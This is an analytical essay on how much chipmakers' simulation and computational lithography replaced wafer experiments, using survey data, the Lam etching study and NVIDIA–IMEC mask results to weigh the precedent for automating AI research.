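# How well chipmaking's replacement of experiments by computing models the automation of AI research

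## What did chipmakers replace with computing, and why compare it with AI research?

Chipmakers develop new manufacturing processes by running trials on silicon wafers, the thin discs on which they build chips. Since the 1970s they have also used computers to calculate how some of those trials would turn out. These calculations are of two main kinds. Technology computer-aided design (TCAD) simulates manufacturing steps and the transistors they produce. Computational lithography calculates how light will print a circuit pattern on a wafer, and how to change the printing mask or the light source to produce the intended pattern.

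People who expect AI systems to take over much of AI research sometimes cite this history as a precedent. They argue that chipmakers have already moved part of their research from the laboratory to the computer, and that the better chips that followed made further computing cheaper. How well the precedent applies depends on what the computing replaced. A simulation may save a wafer or an engineer's working hours, or it may save neither if engineers use it to attempt something they couldn't have tried before. The comparison is also awkward because an AI experiment is already a computation.

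### Developing a process by trial

Making a chip takes hundreds of steps. Some deposit a thin film, some print a pattern in a light-sensitive coating called resist, and some etch material away with a plasma. For each step, engineers choose conditions such as pressure, power, gas flow and temperature. They process a batch of wafers under those conditions, measure the results, revise the conditions and try again. Each of these physical trials is a wafer experiment.

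The main constraint for a single step is money. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, put the cost of each experiment at more than $1,000, including the wafer, the plasma equipment and the electron microscopy. Engineers therefore test only about a hundred combinations of settings, out of potentially many trillions. To study how engineers choose, the team, from the equipment maker Lam Research, had six process engineers play a game in which they looked for the cheapest way to find settings that etch a deep, narrow hole to specification on simulated wafers. The engineers tried about four combinations per batch and almost always changed only one or two settings at a time. They improved quickly at first, then much more slowly as they tried to satisfy every measurement at once. Senior engineers spent roughly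 half as much as junior ones for the same progress, so the number of trials a process needs depends on who chooses them as well as on the physics.

Time limits experiments on a complete process. A change to an early step can spoil a later one, and engineers learn this only after the wafers have gone through many steps. A test batch usually takes two to three months to process, not counting measurement, so a team that waits for each result before choosing its next conditions gets at most six rounds a year. Each generation of manufacturing technology, called a process node (such as 28 nm or 2 nm), requires many such rounds.

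### What the computer calculates

In TCAD, a process simulator models the manufacturing steps in order on a small region of the wafer surface, calculating how each step changes the shape, materials and mechanical stress. The result is a virtual transistor. A device simulator then solves the equations for the movement of electric charge through that structure to predict how much current will flow at a given voltage. Guichard, Weinbub and colleagues, in *Driving Four Decades of TCAD Innovation*, trace the method to the 1960s and 1970s, when devices became too complex for the formulas engineers had relied on. Commercial tools followed in the 1980s. Guichard and colleagues work for Silvaco, which sells such tools, and they describe TCAD's aim as fewer physical wafer cycles.

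A more specific account comes from a user of the tools, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Wu and Diaz described its practice in 2013 in *Expanding Role of Predictive TCAD in Advanced Technology Development*. Early in a new node, when engineers have few measurements, simulation narrows the list of materials and transistor designs before anyone makes them. During development, it helps engineers diagnose experimental results and predict the effects of changes. In production, it gives quick predictions that guide further experiments. Only the early screening clearly replaces trials. In the later stages, much of the benefit comes from choosing trials better and understanding their results sooner.

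Computational lithography deals with a narrower problem. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask, and a lens focuses the image onto the resist. The light spreads as it passes the edges of the pattern, and the lens cannot collect all of it, so the printed shape differs from the shape on the mask. Corners come out rounded and lines come out too short, by amounts that depend on the neighboring shapes. The routine remedy is optical proximity correction (OPC). In its usual form, software predicts the printed pattern, compares it with the intended one, shifts the edges of the mask shapes and repeats until the two match closely enough. Engineers prepare a recipe of models, rules and settings for each chip layer. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, says chipmakers often combine OPC with adjustments to the illumination.

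*Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls computational lithography by far the largest computing workload in semiconductor manufacturing, because a modern chip layout contains trillions of shapes and all of them must be simulated and corrected. The field began in the 1990s with simple rules and now includes inverse lithography, which starts from the desired print and solves for the mask that would produce it. The ITRS's *Modeling and Simulation* (2009), a chapter of the chip industry's shared technology roadmap, counted lithography modelling as part of TCAD in the broad sense. This section separates them because a TCAD run gives engineers a prediction, whereas an OPC run gives them a corrected mask design, which goes into the product.

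Both methods depend on calibration, which means adjusting a simulator's parameters until its output matches measurements on real wafers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Process Model Precision* describes calibrating a model of the thin silicon fin at the centre of a common type of transistor. The targets were widths and depths measured from a microscope cross-section. Engineers ran 1,000 simulations to find which ten of 33 model variables most affected the fin's profile, then another 2,000 to produce data for fitting those ten. The largest error was 0.7 nm in the best of the four fits listed and 2.5 nm in the worst. Because the engineers fitted the model to these same measurements, the errors don't show how well it would predict a fin made under new conditions.

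The ITRS chapter raised the same difficulty for the whole field. Many physical effects act on a wafer at once, and engineers need well-chosen experiments to separate them if the model is to predict new results rather than only fit existing ones. Any count of the experiments saved by simulation therefore has to subtract those used for calibration. Even after calibration, there is still a reality gap, which is the difference between the simulation's predictions and the physical process. Wu and Diaz add that simulation would help most at the start of a node, before reliable data exist to calibrate it.

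### The same cycle in AI research

AI research has a similar loop. A researcher has an idea, such as a new way to filter a model's training text, and writes the code for it. The researcher then trains one model with the change and one without, evaluates both on a set of test tasks, and revises the idea. The code and data correspond to the process conditions, the training run to the batch of wafers, and the evaluation to the measurement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in nearly the same way, into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but large runs are harder because researchers have to spread them over many machines, watch for signs of failure and sometimes intervene.

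Some AI systems already carry out the whole loop. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes one that first checks whether an idea works, then tunes the training settings, runs the main experiments, and finally removes components one at a time to see what each contributed. Tuning ends when training has stabilised and the code has run successfully on at least two datasets. The last two stages end when the computing budget runs out, much as a process engineer stops experimenting when there is no money left for wafers.

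That budget is research compute, the computing that an AI laboratory uses for experiments rather than for serving users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly in 2025 between research and development and serving users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only around 10% of it paid for the final training of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Final training's share was about 23% at MiniMax and about 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. These figures measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final training's share of the actual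 calculations could be higher.

The other main input is cognitive labour, the thinking and coding that research requires, whether people or AI systems do it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the pace of software progress as a product of these two inputs. It also raises the obvious worry about automating only cognitive labour, which is that researchers would still need compute to run experiments and find out what works, however many AI systems could write the code.

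### Three substitutions

"Computing replaced experiments" can describe three different changes, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Computing can replace a physical trial, as when an engineer simulates an etch instead of etching a wafer. The engineer still decides what to simulate and interprets the output, and may work longer hours because simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials.

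Computing can also replace an engineer's labour while the trials continue. For example, an algorithm might choose the next settings for a real plasma chamber instead of an engineer. Kanarik and colleagues isolated this change in a game where people and algorithms worked on the same simulated wafers, so that only the chooser differed. The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which picks each trial using a statistical model built from the results so far. Working alone, they beat the best engineer's cost of $105,000 in only 13 of 300 attempts. When that engineer did the early search and the best algorithm finished the job, the median cost fell to $52,000.

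Spending on trials fell by half. The game charged $1,000 for each combination of settings and $1,000 for each batch, but nothing for anyone's time. The result therefore shows that better choices reduce the number of experiments needed, but we can learn little from it about how much labour the algorithm saved. The charges also somewhat disadvantaged the algorithms, which submitted one combination per batch and paid $2,000 for each, while an engineer who submitted four at once paid $1,250 per combination.

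By automating AI research, most people mean replacing human labour with AI labour. Chan and colleagues use the term for anything from an AI system that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out the entire process. An AI system that writes the code for a training run saves a programmer an afternoon, but the run costs as much as before. If coding was limiting the laboratory's work, the number of runs will probably go up. TCAD mostly helped chipmaking by replacing physical trials, while most claims about AI research concern replacing people, so the argument from precedent has to show how the first bears on the second.

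### The argument from precedent

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, replied to a version of this argument in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. The argument was that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, already reinforces itself because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work on ten-year-old computers, and guessed that the next doubling would take about nineteen months instead of eighteen. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on such machines. Yudkowsky thought clusters of old computers would manage, but conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real problem. TCAD and a good part of computational lithography are simulations of this kind, so his guess settles little about the replacement of experiments by computing.

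Yudkowsky's main point was that engineers who run on computers differ from engineers who use them. If the researchers are themselves software, and chip speed doubles after every eighteen months of their working time, then after one doubling they think twice as fast. The next doubling takes nine calendar months, the one after that four and a half, and the whole series sums to 36 months. Ordinary progress makes computer speed $s = e^{t}$, where $t$ is calendar time. If speed depends instead on the researchers' own elapsed time $y$, then $dy/dt = e^{y}$, whose solution $y = -\ln(C - t)$ goes to infinity at the finite date $C$. Yudkowsky meant this as an illustration, not a forecast, and it rests on the large assumption that the researchers' instruments speed up along with their thinking.

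The two cases also differ in which technology is being improved. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops: AI improves AI software, AI improves chip designs, and AI and robots build more chips. The chipmaking precedent concerns chip technology, whereas automated AI research would start with software, using the chips the laboratory already has.

Set out in full, the argument has four premises, and each can fail separately.

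1. Computing replaced physical trials in chipmaking. The test is how many wafer experiments process simulation saved, and whether computational lithography saved trials at all or mainly made new patterns possible.

2. This saved labour and time. Fewer batches would save months directly. Labour needs its own test, which is whether engineering jobs disappeared or moved into simulation.

3. Better chips then made the computing cheaper. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, from the chip designer NVIDIA and the research centre IMEC, report OPC runs up to 57 times faster on graphics processors than on the conventional processors that production uses. New hardware was only part of the reason. Calculating the optical image often takes about half the running time, so even an infinitely fast chip for that part would only double the overall speed, and the team had to rewrite the rest of the software as well.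 Meanwhile the workload has grown faster than transistors have improved. Whether cheaper computing led to savings or to more ambitious masks is again a question about computational lithography and new patterns.

4. AI research will go the same way, only faster. Four questions bear on this: what changes when the experiment is itself a computation, whether researchers can predict an experiment instead of running it, whether more research labour can make up for limited compute, and whether AI is reducing researchers' work or changing it.

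## How many wafer experiments did process simulation save?

The closest thing to a measurement is a 2008 questionnaire. Engineers who used TCAD estimated that it had cut development costs by a little under 30% and development time by about 30%. The Japanese engineers among them estimated that it had cut trial wafers and trial runs by 27 to 28%. All of these estimates cover only projects in which simulation had worked. No later survey seems to have replaced them.

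### The 2008 survey

The survey grew out of a dispute over whether the benefits of simulation could be quantified. According to JEITA's *WG10 モデリング＆シミュレーション* (2008), the modelling chapter of a report by Japan's electronics industry association, Japanese members of the roadmap's modelling group proposed around 2000 that the roadmap state how much TCAD should save. The proposal failed because they had no data to support it. In 2002 they surveyed engineers in Japan, and the roadmap adopted a target of a 40% cut in development costs based on the answers. The target stayed the same from 2003 until the international survey of 2008.

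The 2009 ITRS chapter describes the method. Members of the modelling group passed the questionnaire to TCAD users at their own institutions, who filled it in anonymously online. Most of the users worked at chipmakers, and a few at equipment companies and research institutes. The organisers did not invite TCAD developers, which removed the most obvious source of bias. Respondents thought back to their "success cases", estimated by what percentage simulation had reduced time and cost in them, and gave the average. They also said what they hoped for by 2012. JEITA reports these results:

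| | Japan, 2002 | Japan, 2008 | All regions, 2008 | All regions, hoped for by 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in development cost | 26% | 26% | 27% | 37% |
| Cut in development time | 30% | 27% | 30% | 39% |

The two accounts of the survey differ slightly. JEITA counts 141 responses, 63 of them from Japan. The ITRS chapter counts more than 130 valid questionnaires and gives savings of about 32% in time and 30% in cost, though it prints "development time" twice, and the second is presumably a slip for cost. The ITRS count may exclude some invalid answers, but neither document explains the gap, and a difference of two or three points changes little here.

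The ITRS also split the questionnaires by how they had arrived, found no significant difference between the two groups, and took this as a sign that the results were statistically valid. The agreement is decent evidence that a different sample of users would have given similar answers, but much weaker evidence that the answers were right, because both groups were making the same kind of guess.

The figures that bear most directly on how many experiments simulation saved are those for trial wafers and trial runs, which come from a part of the questionnaire about saving energy. JEITA reports them only for Japan, where one fell by 27% and the other by 28%, again averaged over success cases. The same respondents reported a 27% saving in time. These figures could be so close because the schedule depends mainly on how many batches go through the factory, or because each engineer had a single rough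 number in mind and used it for every question.

Japanese respondents could also name up to three ways in which TCAD had helped them and up to three things they wanted from it. The most common reported uses were developing the next generation of technology (22% of answers), developing variants of existing products (19%), optimisation (19%) and understanding physical phenomena (16%). "Replacing experiments" appears only among the things they wanted, with 10% of answers. The two questions offered different categories, so some respondents may already have replaced experiments, and the reported cuts in trial runs suggest that some had. But the answers fit an older description of the job by Mar (1996), who wrote from Intel in *The application of TCAD in industry* that the key was to "multiply information from available experimental wafers". An engineer who works this way may run as many wafers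 as before and learn more from each.

Respondents' complaints suggest what kept simulation from replacing more experiments. The most common, at 39%, was that the simulator produced implausible results, followed by complicated input formats at 18%. An engineer who doesn't believe a simulated result has to run the wafer anyway, so they spend time on both the simulation and the experiment.

### Why the saving stayed flat

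Simulation software and computers improved greatly between 2002 and 2008, but the reported saving did not grow. Within Japan, the time saved fell from 30% to 27%, though with 63 respondents that could easily be noise. JEITA's committee concluded that modelling had only kept pace with the technology it had to model. As transistors shrank, effects that engineers could once ignore began to matter, and the new models were needed to account for them. The committee added that the cost of developing each product was rising, so a constant percentage saving should have saved more money.

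This reading is plausible, and the field's later history supports it. Guichard and colleagues describe how three-dimensional transistors, new materials and quantum effects have each required heavier simulations, particularly since about 2010. But the survey data can't confirm this reading, because two surveys six years apart would also look the same if engineers simply tend to think of a successful tool as one that saves about 30%.

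For the comparison with AI research, the flat trend in the percentage of time saved matters at least as much as its size. With a constant 30% saving, each process node takes 30% less time than it would have without simulation, but it can still take longer than the previous node if the underlying work grows faster than simulation can remove it. A self-reinforcing loop would require that percentage to rise from node to node, but it apparently stayed flat between 2002 and 2008.

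### How much faster is 30% less time?

If simulation removes a fraction $r$ of development time, the speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{1 - r}.$$

With $r = 0.3$, this gives $1/0.7$, or about 1.43. A process that would have taken 30 months to develop takes 21. At two to three months per test batch, 30 months allows about twelve rounds of wafers, and simulation saves three or four of them.

Faster computers do little to raise this number. Suppose simulation takes over work that took 30% of the schedule, while the other 70% stays on wafers. If simulation is ten times as fast as the work it replaces, the total time falls to $0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73$ of the original, a speed-up of 1.37. If it is a hundred times as fast, the speed-up is 1.42. Even an instantaneous simulator would only reach 1.43, because the remaining wafer work takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and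 it applies to any process in which only some steps get faster.

To speed up development further, engineers have to do more of the work in simulation instead of on wafers. The 39% saving that respondents hoped for by 2012 would have made development 1.64 times as fast. Doubling the pace requires removing half of the development time, and a tenfold speed-up requires removing 90%. Faster hardware can help indirectly, since it lets engineers run more detailed models, and they may skip a trial if the model is more accurate. That gain depends on the models' accuracy, which respondents complained about most.

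### Why the average saving was probably smaller

The question about success cases left out every project in which simulation produced nonsense or arrived too late to affect a decision, and nobody asked how common these were. If simulation saved 30% in half of all projects and nothing in the rest, and the projects were of similar length, the average saving would be 15% and the speed-up about 1.18x. Failed attempts also used resources, which would lower the average further.

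It's also unclear what the 30% is a percentage of. The questionnaire asked about "development/analysis time", which an engineer could read as the time for one task. Someone who used TCAD to trace a leaking transistor in seven weeks instead of ten might reasonably have written 30%. The whole process node would have arrived three weeks sooner at best, and no sooner if some other problem was holding it up.

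No company develops the same process both with and without simulation, so every respondent had to imagine how development would have gone without it. The published questions also include no instruction to subtract the wafers used for calibration, and each new generation needs new calibration wafers.

The ITRS considered the new figures too low. It attributed the drop from the old target to projects not using simulation to its full potential and to some respondents knowing little about how to use it properly. TCAD may well have been able to save more, but that doesn't make the figures too low as an estimate of what it did save. A better reason to think the survey missed something is that some benefits don't shorten the schedule, such as a better transistor after the same number of trials. Still, 30% looks more like an upper bound than a central estimate of the time and wafers saved across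 all projects in 2008.

### Later figures

Later documents give higher numbers, but these don't come from new data. *TCAD Challenges and some Fraunhofer Solutions* (Lorenz, 2011), a paper from a German research institute that develops simulation tools, cites savings for 2011 of 35% in cost and 37% in time in "best practice cases". These roadmap figures were interpolated linearly between the 2008 averages and the savings hoped for in 2012, so they don't show that savings rose after 2008. For cost, three quarters of the way from 27% to 37% is 34.5%, and for time, three quarters of the way from 30% to 39% is 36.75%.

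Nobody seems to have checked whether the hoped-for savings were achieved. The 2009 roadmap called for better ways to evaluate what simulation contributes, partly to attract funding for simulation research. The 2013 edition of the ITRS chapter left out the table with the savings estimate because it needed updating, and promised a new version for 2014. *TCAD* (Lorenz, 2023), a talk on the history of the field, still cited the roadmap's estimate as the sign that simulation had become indispensable to industry.

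Other sources give calculations or targets. *Modelling the effectiveness of computer-aided development projects in the semiconductor industry* (Saha, 2010) proposed a mathematical model that managers could use to calculate the advantage of TCAD over trial and error, but the results of such a model depend on its assumptions. In January 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, announced $285 million for an institute that would develop "digital twins", virtual copies of chips and machinery. The institute aimed to cut development cycles by 35% and costs by more than 40% within five years, which is close to the hopes of 2008. The Commerce Department cancelled the funding that December (Plant Services, *$285 million in federal CHIPS Act funding cancelled for Durham-based Smart USA*).

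Even an article in Semiconductor Engineering promoting tools from Synopsys, a large TCAD supplier, says that reliance on wafers "cannot be eliminated but it can be decreased". *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, a review from February 2026, describes a future in which only a few well-chosen physical runs are needed, to calibrate and check the virtual ones. It presents this as a prospect, even though commercial TCAD tools have existed for some four decades.

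### Saving trials by choosing them better

Computing can also save wafers by helping engineers decide which ones to run, even without predicting the results. The evidence for this is better, because Kanarik and colleagues could run the same search hundreds of times in their simulated etching game at Lam Research. Real wafers would have cost too much, and variation among wafers, machines and measurements would have made the results harder to compare.

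A player chose values for 11 settings, and the simulator returned six measurements of the etched hole and a picture of its cross-section. All six measurements had to meet the specification, and a random combination of settings had a 0.003% chance of achieving this.

Three of the six engineers had more than seven years' experience, and three had less than one. The best senior engineer spent $105,000, enough to test about 84 combinations in 21 batches of four at the game's prices.

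The researchers then ran three Bayesian optimisation algorithms, which contained no information about etching, 100 times each. Each run started with 32 random combinations and then proposed more one at a time. The researchers stopped a run if its cost reached $105,000 before it met the target. The best algorithm beat the expert in 11% of its runs, and the other two did so in 2% or less. The researchers let one run continue past the limit, and it met the target at a cost of $739,000.

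Combining the expert with the algorithms worked much better. The researchers stopped the expert's game at five different points and gave the algorithms the results so far, along with narrower ranges for the settings. The expert chose these ranges but had no further say. With the earliest handover, all three algorithms still lost to the expert more often than they won. All three did best with the third handover, where the strongest finished for a median total of $52,000, including what the expert had already spent. With later handovers the cost rose again.

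A good part of the success came from the narrower ranges. A random combination within them had a 0.27% chance of meeting the target, 90 times higher than before. Kanarik and colleagues estimate that a series of random guesses within these ranges would succeed about 13% of the time, slightly more often than the best algorithm did from scratch. The expert contributed mainly by knowing which settings to rule out, which an algorithm without that knowledge has to learn by running experiments on wafers.

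Close to the target, the advantage passed from the engineers to the algorithm. The settings interact strongly there, so a change that fixes the width at the top of the hole can spoil the width at the bottom. Engineers progressed slowly because they changed only one or two settings at a time. An algorithm can change all the settings at once, and by then it had relevant data to fit its statistical model to. This explains why the total cost fell and then rose as the handover moved later. At first, each extra result from the expert saved more than it cost by helping the algorithm. Past the third handover point, the algorithm would mostly have chosen better trials than the expert did.

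The saving in wafers was probably larger than the halved cost suggests, because each combination cost more on average when an algorithm chose it than when an engineer did. The $52,000 bought between 26 and 42 combinations, depending on how the spending was divided between expert and algorithm, which is at most half of the expert's 84. The saving in time is less certain for a laboratory that has to wait for each batch. The same $52,000 could have paid for as many as 26 batches if nearly all of them held one combination, compared with about 21 for the expert alone.

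These savings are also for a single step, and the researchers found the best handover point only by trying five. Kanarik and colleagues say that engineers would need a way to find it in advance. The size of the saving also depended on which engineer worked with which algorithm. The simulator reproduced real etching only qualitatively. Richard Gottscho of Lam, a co-author of the study, called it "not precisely predictive" in a 2024 talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*. The dollar figures may not carry over to a factory, where machines drift and measurements are noisy, but this hardly affects the comparison between players, who all used the same simulator.

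Amdahl's law limits the total saving here too. Nearly half of the hundreds of steps in making a chip use complex plasma processes of this general kind. If those steps accounted for half of the development budget, which is only a guess, halving the cost of developing each one would cut the total by a quarter. That is close to the saving TCAD users reported in 2008, and it would come on top of whatever TCAD already saves.

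More recent work has tried to improve on Lam's result. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) introduces a method that needed fewer trials than either human engineers alone or Lam's combination of engineers and Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation on its own failed again. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025), an algorithm tuned the laser that cuts a finished wafer into chips, and an engineer then refined its best settings by hand in a single round. In Lam's study, the engineers had gone first. The laser trials were physical, and the researchers measured chip strength with ten bending tests for each side of the chip during the search and fifteen when they checked the final settings.

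Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms could take over earlier if they had an engineer's background knowledge. Language models make it much easier to supply that knowledge than it was in 2023. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that reads process manuals, studies the chip layout around each error and edits the recipe for correcting a lithography mask. The agent is allowed ten evaluations per case, and each is a run of commercial OPC software, so it can use all ten without using a wafer.

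## Did computational lithography save trials, or make new patterns possible?

Computational lithography mostly made new patterns possible. Running optical proximity correction (OPC) uses no wafers, but it usually doesn't save any, because nobody could correct a whole chip by printing it, measuring it and trying again. Without the computing, chipmakers would have printed coarser patterns or paid for more elaborate ways of printing fine ones. The main exception is the lithography simulators that engineers use while developing a process, which probably do save trials, though there is little evidence of how many.

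### One turn of the correction loop

OPC software first cuts the outline of each mask shape into short segments that it can move outwards or inwards. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe the rest of the loop as it works in cuLitho, NVIDIA's lithography software for graphics processors (GPUs).

The software first predicts the print. It calculates the brightness of the light at each point $r$ on the wafer as

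$$I(r) = \sum_k w_k \, |(O \otimes \Phi_k)(r)|^2.$$

Here $O$ is the light as it leaves the mask. Each $\Phi_k$ describes one way the lens and the light source spread that light, $w_k$ is its weight, and $\otimes$ applies the spreading across the whole pattern. The software then blurs the result a little more to imitate the chemistry of the resist, and draws the edge of the printed shape wherever the brightness crosses a fixed threshold.

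Next the software measures the edge placement error, which is the distance between each printed edge and its intended position. In the simplest version, it calculates the correction by dividing this error by the number of nanometres the printed edge moves for each nanometre the mask edge moves. Suppose a line ends 4 nm short of its target, and the printed end moves 2 nm for every 1 nm on the mask (both measured at the scale of the wafer). The software then moves the mask edge out by 2 nm, provided the new shape still meets the mask maker's rules on minimum widths and gaps.

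One move rarely removes the whole error, because the neighboring segments move at the same time and their light overlaps. The 4 nm error might still be 1 nm in the next simulation, so the software repeats the cycle. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran a conventional correction for 16 cycles to produce finished masks, then trained a neural network to predict the finished mask from the design. Starting from that prediction halves the number of cycles and makes the run 1.7 times as fast, not counting the time spent training the network, which happens once.

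### Why nobody could do this on wafers

The team's test patterns contained 1.6 billion shapes on 22 mm², a square less than 5 mm on a side. Each shape has at least four edges, so there were at least 6.4 billion edges to place.

To run the loop physically, engineers would have to make a mask, print a wafer, measure every edge under an electron microscope, and then make a new mask. When the researchers checked their finished wafers, they took 7,350 microscope images and extracted 1.46 million width measurements, about 200 per image. At that rate, measuring every edge once would require 32 million images. If we assume that a microscope takes one image per second, the imaging for one pass through the loop would take about a year. Sixteen passes would require about sixteen years and sixteen masks. A full-size pattern for just one layer of a chip covers about 858 mm², 39 times the area of this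 one.

More microscopes would help, and memory chips would be easier because they repeat the same few patterns many times. But the count already favors physical trials, because it assumes engineers can correct every edge in parallel and leaves out the time needed to make each mask.

If chipmakers had not simulated those edges, they would realistically have used a simple set of rules and a looser pattern, perhaps with a few more test wafers to refine the rules, rather than measuring every edge. The rules of early OPC, such as adding a small hammerhead to the end of every line, applied across the whole chip. They work less well as shapes get closer together, because the right correction for one edge depends increasingly on its neighbors.

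### The scale of the computing

Singh, who works at NVIDIA, writes in *TSMC and NVIDIA Transform Semiconductor Manufacturing With Accelerated Computing* that a typical set of masks for one chip can take 30 million or more hours of processor time, or about 3,400 years on a single processor. Singh puts the total at leading-edge chipmakers at tens of billions of hours a year. Inverse lithography takes even more computing. Its users told Semiconductor Engineering that one mask can occupy more than 10,000 processor cores for several days.

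Singh also states that 350 GPU systems can do the work of 40,000 conventional ones. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues later calculated almost the same ratio, with 353 systems replacing 40,690 servers in a factory that corrects 30 full layers a day. Power use would fall from 37.6 to 2.9 megawatts. Both comparisons come from the company that sells the GPUs, and the second is a projection from measured speeds.

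Chipmakers have kept buying more computing for lithography as processors got cheaper, and the number of OPC engineers has grown too. If the computing mainly replaced trials, chipmakers could have kept the savings from cheaper processors instead. Buehler-Garcia (2026), in *Scaling Computational Lithography with GPUs & AI*, attributes the rising demand to denser designs, larger chips and additional physics in the models at every node.

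### What chipmakers got for it

The standard formula for the finest pattern that a lithography machine (a scanner) can print in one exposure is

$$\text{half-pitch} = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}.$$

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so half the pitch is roughly the width of a line. The wavelength of the light is $\lambda$, and $NA$ measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Shortening the wavelength or increasing $NA$ usually means buying a new scanner. The factor $k_1$ covers everything else, including the mask, the illumination and the resist. In a single exposure, $k_1$ can't go below 0.25, and the printed image gets harder to control as $k_1$ approaches that limit.

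The test patterns at IMEC had a pitch as small as 28 nm, or a half-pitch of 14 nm. The scanner used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and a lens with an $NA$ of 0.33, so $k_1 = 14 \times 0.33 / 13.5$, or about 0.34. On the newest "high-NA" scanners, where $NA$ is 0.55, the same lines would have a $k_1$ of 0.57 and be easier to print. Correction software makes it practical to work at the lower $k_1$, so a chipmaker can print these lines on the scanner it already owns.

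Buehler-Garcia argues that each advance in correction "buys another node" for a fraction of the cost of the next generation of scanner or of multiple patterning, which splits a layer between several masks and exposures. Buehler-Garcia's company, Synopsys, sells correction software, so this isn't a neutral estimate. ASML's *Computational lithography* goes further and calls the latest nodes impossible to manufacture without computational lithography, but ASML also sells such software.

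Chipmakers' own decisions are better evidence. EUV scanners arrived too late for the 22 nm and 14 nm nodes, so chipmakers used older light sources, multiple patterning and heavier computation. TSMC is now making a similar choice. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that TSMC will not use high-NA scanners for its next two nodes, A16 and A14, and gives computational lithography as one reason the older machines can be used for more nodes. TSMC also plans to use multiple patterning, so software is only part of the explanation.

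Inverse lithography shows the same effect over a longer period. Researchers proposed it in the 1980s, and companies were selling it by 2006, but for years chipmakers mostly used it on small problem areas because computing a mask for a whole chip took too long. Faster hardware is now making whole-chip use practical. That hardware has hardly reduced the number of wafer experiments, because chipmakers have used it to calculate masks they could not have calculated before.

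### What happened when IMEC printed the masks

The February 2026 paper by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues is the clearest test of what extra computing achieves, because the team printed the results on silicon. They looked at focus errors. A scanner never holds every part of a wafer at exactly the right distance from the lens, and a mask that prints well in focus may fail 45 nm out of focus, where isolated lines can shrink until they break. OPC can guard against this by simulating three focus positions instead of one and balancing the errors. The team thought this would take far too much computing on conventional processors, so they corrected their baseline masks for perfect focus only.

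GPUs ran the same in-focus correction 34 times as fast as the baseline, and 57 times as fast when the neural network supplied the first guess. Adding the other two focus positions reduced these speedups to 14 and 24 times. Correcting at all three positions took about 2.4 times as long as correcting in focus alone, but the extra time was less than 3% of the time that the GPUs and the neural network had saved.

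The two sets of masks printed about equally well in perfect focus, but the new masks did better out of focus. The range of focus over which the patterns printed acceptably, the team's measure of the process window, grew 35%, from 59 to 80 nm. The average error in line width fell 19%, from 3.7 to 3.0 nm. The paper's abstract presents the 19% as an improvement in edge placement error, but the team measured line width on the wafers, and a line of the right width can still be in the wrong place.

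Seven of the eleven authors work for NVIDIA and the other four for IMEC. The authors also chose the baseline, and they measured mainly representative and difficult parts of the patterns. Still, the improvement appeared on real wafers, so it can't be an artefact of the simulator.

Conventional processors running the same correction should produce the same masks as GPUs. If the harder correction also takes 2.4 times as long on conventional processors, a chipmaker could have had the wider focus range years ago by more than doubling its computing for those layers. The GPUs made that extra computing affordable. The project didn't save any wafer experiments, and it used some to check the result.

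It is less clear how much of the speed-up carries over to production. The team projected that the 57-fold gain in speed would cut computing cost per layer by a factor of 5.7, because GPU systems are so expensive. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced that cuLitho gives TSMC a 20 to 50% improvement in "cost effectiveness or cycle time" for the same cost of ownership. Even if 50% means half the time, that is only a factor of two. The announcement doesn't explain the gap. TSMC may have started from faster software than the paper's baseline, or used some of the gain for harder corrections, as the researchers did.

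### The trials that lithography simulation does save

The best case that computation saved trials comes from a different kind of software, which engineers use to study small areas in detail while they are still choosing a resist, an illumination or a mask design. KLA's *PROLITH™ 2020b and PROLITH™ Enterprise 2020b* describes a simulator that spares engineers from making masks or printing "hundreds of test wafers". Synopsys' *Predicting Silicon Behavior Years before Test Wafers* reports that each test run takes months and costs millions of dollars.

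Full-chip simulation can also save trials if engineers use it to check a design. Granik, Cobb and Toublan, of the software company Mentor Graphics, simulated the printed image of an entire chip to find places where the circuit would fail or break manufacturing rules. They report that this reduces the number of test cycles. This seems very likely, because chipmakers would otherwise have printed a wafer and found the faults there.

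Trials are getting slower. Synopsys engineers quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Charting The Frontiers Of Photomask Technology And Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* say that a wafer experiment now takes six months instead of three, and that development cycles have grown from 24 months to 36. A team that waits for each result used to have time for eight rounds and now has time for six. The engineers, whose company sells the simulator, say their goal is to use simulation to get back to about two years, which would leave time for only four rounds. Simulation would then have to remove two of the six rounds, or a third, which is close to the 30% that TCAD users reported in 2008.

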